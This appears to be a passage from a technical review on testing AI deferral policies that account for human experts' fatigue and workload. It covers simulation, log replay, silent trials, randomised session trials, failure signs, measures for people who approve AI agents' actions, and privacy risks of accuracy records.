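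### Simulation, including simulation of the wrong curve

A simulation can reveal programming errors and show how well a policy performs if the assumed fatigue curve is right, but not whether people follow that curve.

One useful test uses an expert who never tires. A load-aware policy should then match the standard rule, so any lead comes from something other than load awareness, such as better training. FALCON's lead with the sustained expert is only weak evidence of such another cause, because that expert's accuracy still varied somewhat.

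The designer should also simulate experts who differ from the planned one. In the shared-load example, write s for the slope of the expert's decline, which the designer assumed to be 0.3. Total accuracy when the system defers a share d of the cases is

A(d) = 0.75 + 0.45d − (0.25 + s) · d²

If the true slope is 0.5, the best share is 0.45 / (2 × 0.75) = 0.30, with a total accuracy of 81.8%. The planned share of 0.41 gives 80.9%. The table repeats this for other slopes:

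| True slope | Best share for that slope | Planned share (41%) | Myopic rule that knows the slope | Ignoring load (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 89.2% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.1 | 89.5% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 87.2% |
| 0.3 | 84.2% | 84.2% | 82.9% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 80.9% | 80.1% | 54.8% |

When the expert tires faster than planned, the planned share loses about one point and still beats a myopic rule that uses the true curve. Ignoring load gives 54.8%, about 20 points below the AI alone. The plan loses more, about 6 points, if load is harmless, because it withholds cases that the expert would have decided better. A designer who cannot measure the slope precisely should at least find out whether it is close to zero.

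### Replaying logged answers

Replay runs the new policy over past sessions and uses the answers that people gave at the time. Unlike most simulations, it accounts for some cases being hard for people. However, detecting small gains still requires long records. Judging by the width of Mou and colleagues' interval for annotator 54, an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.8 points would require nearly 800 answers from that person, about four times as many as were available.

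Replaying a log doesn't show how people would have performed under a different load. Suppose a radiologist read 60 exams one morning and lost 0.15 points of accuracy with each one, and the new policy would have deferred only every third exam. The radiologist had already read 59 exams before the last one in the log. Under the new policy, they would have read only 19 and been 6 points more accurate on it. Replay therefore undervalues policies that lighten the load and overvalues those that increase it. The log also has no human answers for cases that the old system left to the AI.

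*AI as an intervention* recommends causal off-policy evaluation for retrospective data, which estimates the results of a new policy from decisions made under an old one. A load-aware deferral policy can be tested this way only if the log contains sessions with the workloads that the new policy would produce.

More careful analysis of the same log can also mislead. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of deferral as a medical trial measures the effect of a drug. If the AI's answers to deferred cases are on record, the analyst can score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong, then subtract the AI's score from the expert's to get the effect of each deferral. If they aren't, the analyst can compare cases just above the deferral threshold with cases just below it, a method called regression discontinuity. The paper assumes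 that deferring one case doesn't change the outcome of another, but it can when the expert's errors depend on workload.

The first calculation is still valid as a comparison with the AI alone, because the AI's answers don't depend on anyone's workload. The second is a poor guide to where to put the threshold. At the best deferral share in the shared-load example, regression discontinuity would correctly show that deferral gains 12 points near the threshold. A designer who then moved the threshold until the gain disappeared would end up with the myopic rule and lower total accuracy.

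### Silent running

In a silent trial, a new system processes live cases but nobody acts on its output. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes one in the British health service, where radiologists and clinicians could not see the AI's results. The team reviewed the outputs afterwards and used the findings to configure the system and prepare its safety documents.

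According to *High Time for Pathology AI*, silent running can test a system's reliability, speed, compatibility with the hospital's data and diagnostic performance on incoming cases. It cannot directly show whether workload or reporting time falls. For a deferral policy, it can show how many cases the system would send to people in each hour of a real week, including the worst hour, but not how accurate those people would be.

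A load-aware policy takes workload as an input, which complicates a silent test. If the current system sends a radiologist 60 exams in a morning and the silent policy uses that count, the policy will treat the radiologist as exhausted and record too few deferrals. The designer has to keep a separate, simulated count that rises only when the silent policy would have deferred. A policy that depends on queue length also needs a simulated queue, with reading times taken from people working under the old load.

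There is little agreed practice for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports huge variation in how researchers run and measure them, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* says the method is not yet standardised.

### A staged trial with load varied at random

Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, suggest studying fatigue through randomised trials built into routine work. A trial of a deferral policy should randomise whole sessions, because the more familiar design of randomising individual cases can lead to choosing the wrong policy.

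Suppose a coin toss assigns each case in the shared-load example to either the best rule, which defers 41% of its cases, or the myopic rule, which defers 56%. The same expert reads the deferred cases from both rules, and at the combined load of 49% the expert's accuracy is 80.4%. The best rule then scores 83.3% and the myopic rule 84.2%. If each rule ran alone, the best rule would score 84.2% and the myopic rule 82.9%. The myopic rule scores higher in the mixed trial because the best rule defers fewer cases, which reduces the expert's load and makes the expert more accurate on the cases the myopic rule defers.

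A trial that randomizes whole sessions can draw both the policy and the load each morning. It needs at least three load levels to distinguish a steady decline in accuracy from a sharp drop, and a night between sessions reduces the chance that one day's tiredness affects the next. The trial can begin with loads the team already handles and a second reader on every case. The designer widens the range of loads only while accuracy on the heaviest days stays above a preset limit.

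Test cases from a single pool can again measure accuracy at each load level. To detect a fall from 90% to 85% with 80% power and the usual 5% significance level, the number of labelled reviews needed at each level is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.85)² ≈ 680

This sample size assumes the reviews are independent. If each session contains 20 test cases and results from the same session have a correlation of 0.05, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 1,330 reviews or 67 sessions per level. Detecting a fall of 2 points, from 90% to 88%, would take about 3,800 independent reviews per level.

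The number of labelled cases needed to compare whole policies depends heavily on which policies are compared. In the shared-load example, about 150 labelled cases per policy are enough to show that the best rule beats one that ignores load. Showing that the best rule beats the myopic rule takes about 13,000, and those must include a random sample of the cases that the AI kept. Many organisations could therefore show that load affects their experts' performance, but not that planning ahead beats a simpler rule.

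### Why accuracy–coverage curves mislead

Researchers usually plot total accuracy against coverage, the share of cases the model handles itself. This works when the expert's accuracy is constant. When the expert's errors depend on workload, the number of deferred cases matters, and that number can vary widely at the same coverage.

Take an expert who starts at 95% and loses 0.6 percentage points with each case, an AI that is right on 85% of the cases it keeps, and a coverage of 60%:

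| Cases in the session | Cases for the expert | Expert's average accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 89.3% | 86.7% |
| 200 | 80 | 71.3% | 79.5% |

Both sessions fall at the same point on the horizontal axis. A hospital that chose 60% coverage based on tests with short sessions would lose 7 points on long ones. This problem doesn't show up in FALCON's benchmark, because its simulated experts tire later in longer sessions.

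It would be clearer to plot accuracy against the number of cases deferred per session, or per hour if rest matters, with one curve for each session length, and to show the expert's accuracy separately. The area under an accuracy–coverage curve leaves out all of this information and gives weight to coverages that nobody would choose.

### Signs of failure

| Failure | What the records show |
|---|---|
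| Deferral swings between extremes | The deferral rate keeps reversing while the number and mix of arriving cases stay steady |
| Human accuracy falls at peak hours | Experts get more test cases wrong when arrivals are high |
| Experts receive only hard cases | The AI's confidence on deferred cases falls and reading times rise, while accuracy on test cases holds |
| Experts have too little work to stay alert | Experts miss more test cases, or respond more slowly, after long gaps between deferrals |

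The evidence for swings in the deferral rate comes from calculations and simulations. In the shared-load example with a slope of 0.5, a designer who repeatedly measures the expert and resets the threshold would alternate between deferring 90% of cases and none. An expert who receives 90% of cases is no better than a coin toss, so the new threshold defers nothing. The rested expert then scores 95% on test cases, and the next threshold defers 90% again. Moving only halfway to each new target would settle the rate at 45% in one step. A changing rate is not itself a fault, since Mou and colleagues' system was supposed to keep more images when an annotator's accuracy dropped.

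Evidence on peak hours comes from people, but it doesn't separate the effect of load from the effects of the hour and lost sleep. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors came on average 8.97 hours into the shift and peaked between 10 and 12 hours. For CT angiograms and MRI scans, it gives major discrepancy rates of 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* found a lower correction rate at night than by day in emergency radiology, although the difference was not significant. The night staff handled fewer reports an hour (20.22, compared with 26.12 by day) and had rested for 24 hours before the shift, so either load or sleep could explain the lower rate.

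Good deferral sends people mostly hard cases. In the shared-load example, the AI would be right on 60% of the deferred cases when the system defers 41% of all cases, and on 55% when it defers only 20%. It is much less clear whether a workload of hard cases wears people out. The main simulations cannot show this because they leave out how difficult cases are for the expert.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who rarely need to intervene lose the skill and awareness to do so, an idea they trace to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation". This is a position paper, and some of the research behind it concerns people who use AI for their own work, such as writing essays. That research doesn't establish how many cases a day a person needs to handle to prevent this loss. FALCON can impose a lower limit on human use,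 but its simulated expert performs just as well after being idle, so the tests could not show any benefit to alertness.

Reserving a proportion of decisions for people partly remedies the last two failures. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, recommends this to maintain people's skills and engagement. If the AI is right on 95% of routine cases and the expert on 90%, giving the expert ten such cases results in 0.5 fewer correct decisions on average, and the added load may do further harm.

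### Measures for people who approve agents' actions

The same testing problem is harder when people approve AI agents' requests, because most requests are harmless and a reviewer who approves everything looks efficient. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent is in practice more autonomous than its settings suggest. To show that approval is more than a formality, it calls for evidence on approval times, edit and rejection rates, and the quality of a sample of reviews. It also recommends habituation tests, in which reviewers receive wrong proposals that the system will block before they can do harm.

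Reid and colleagues propose a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, by risk level and time period. This limit has to come from the reviewers' own data. The organisation tracks the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time spent on each request, escalation and override rates, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. When load exceeds the limit, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

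For that, their most useful suggestion is to take past cases, establish the right answers with enough time and resources, and compare them with what reviewers catch at their normal workload. The difference shows which known kinds of error the review misses. Repeating the test at a lighter load would show how much of the difference is due to load. Planted errors take time to accumulate. If 5% of requests contain them, reviewers must check 13,600 requests at each load level to encounter 680 planted errors.

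Approval rates are poor evidence on their own. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving instead of growing trust. Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files and linked 80 of them to users who had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. A dashboard of approvals per hour would show almost no load for these users.

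Yu and colleagues suggest auditing long runs of approvals, rotating reviewers and showing each reviewer their own trend beside later defects. How long a run must be to look suspicious depends on how often approval is the right decision. At the 36.8% approval rate they observed in later reviews, ten approvals in a row would occur by chance about once in 22,000 sequences of ten. At the 97% approval rate Anthropic reported for its coding agent, even 50 approvals in a row would occur by chance about one time in five, so planted errors are a better test there.

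### Accuracy records and worker surveillance

Testing for load requires a record of who decided each case, when, how quickly and whether they were right. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use such records to monitor individual workers, though they don't report a case of this. They say the records should be used only for the deferral decision. They also want experts to be able to override the system, because a policy that classifies someone as unreliable sends more decisions to an AI that may itself be wrong.

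The records are also weaker evidence about individual reviewers than they seem. If two reviewers are both right 90% of the time and each answers 100 test cases, their scores will differ by 5 points or more over a quarter of the time. A manager who ranked staff on these scores would often be ranking them by chance. Reviewers who expect to be ranked may also avoid difficult cases or spend longer on anything that looks like a test, which would make the data unreliable for measuring the effects of load.

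A designer can reduce the risk by deciding in advance which data leave the system. Estimating a team's average fatigue curve requires only a code that links each person's decisions within a session, not their name. A policy that adapts to each expert needs individual estimates, but it can delete the case-by-case record once it has updated them. The personal trends that Yu and colleagues recommend can go only to the reviewer concerned. Streak audits are harder to keep private because someone else has to know who made the approvals, so the organisation should tell reviewers about the audits and agree on what may follow from a flagged run.
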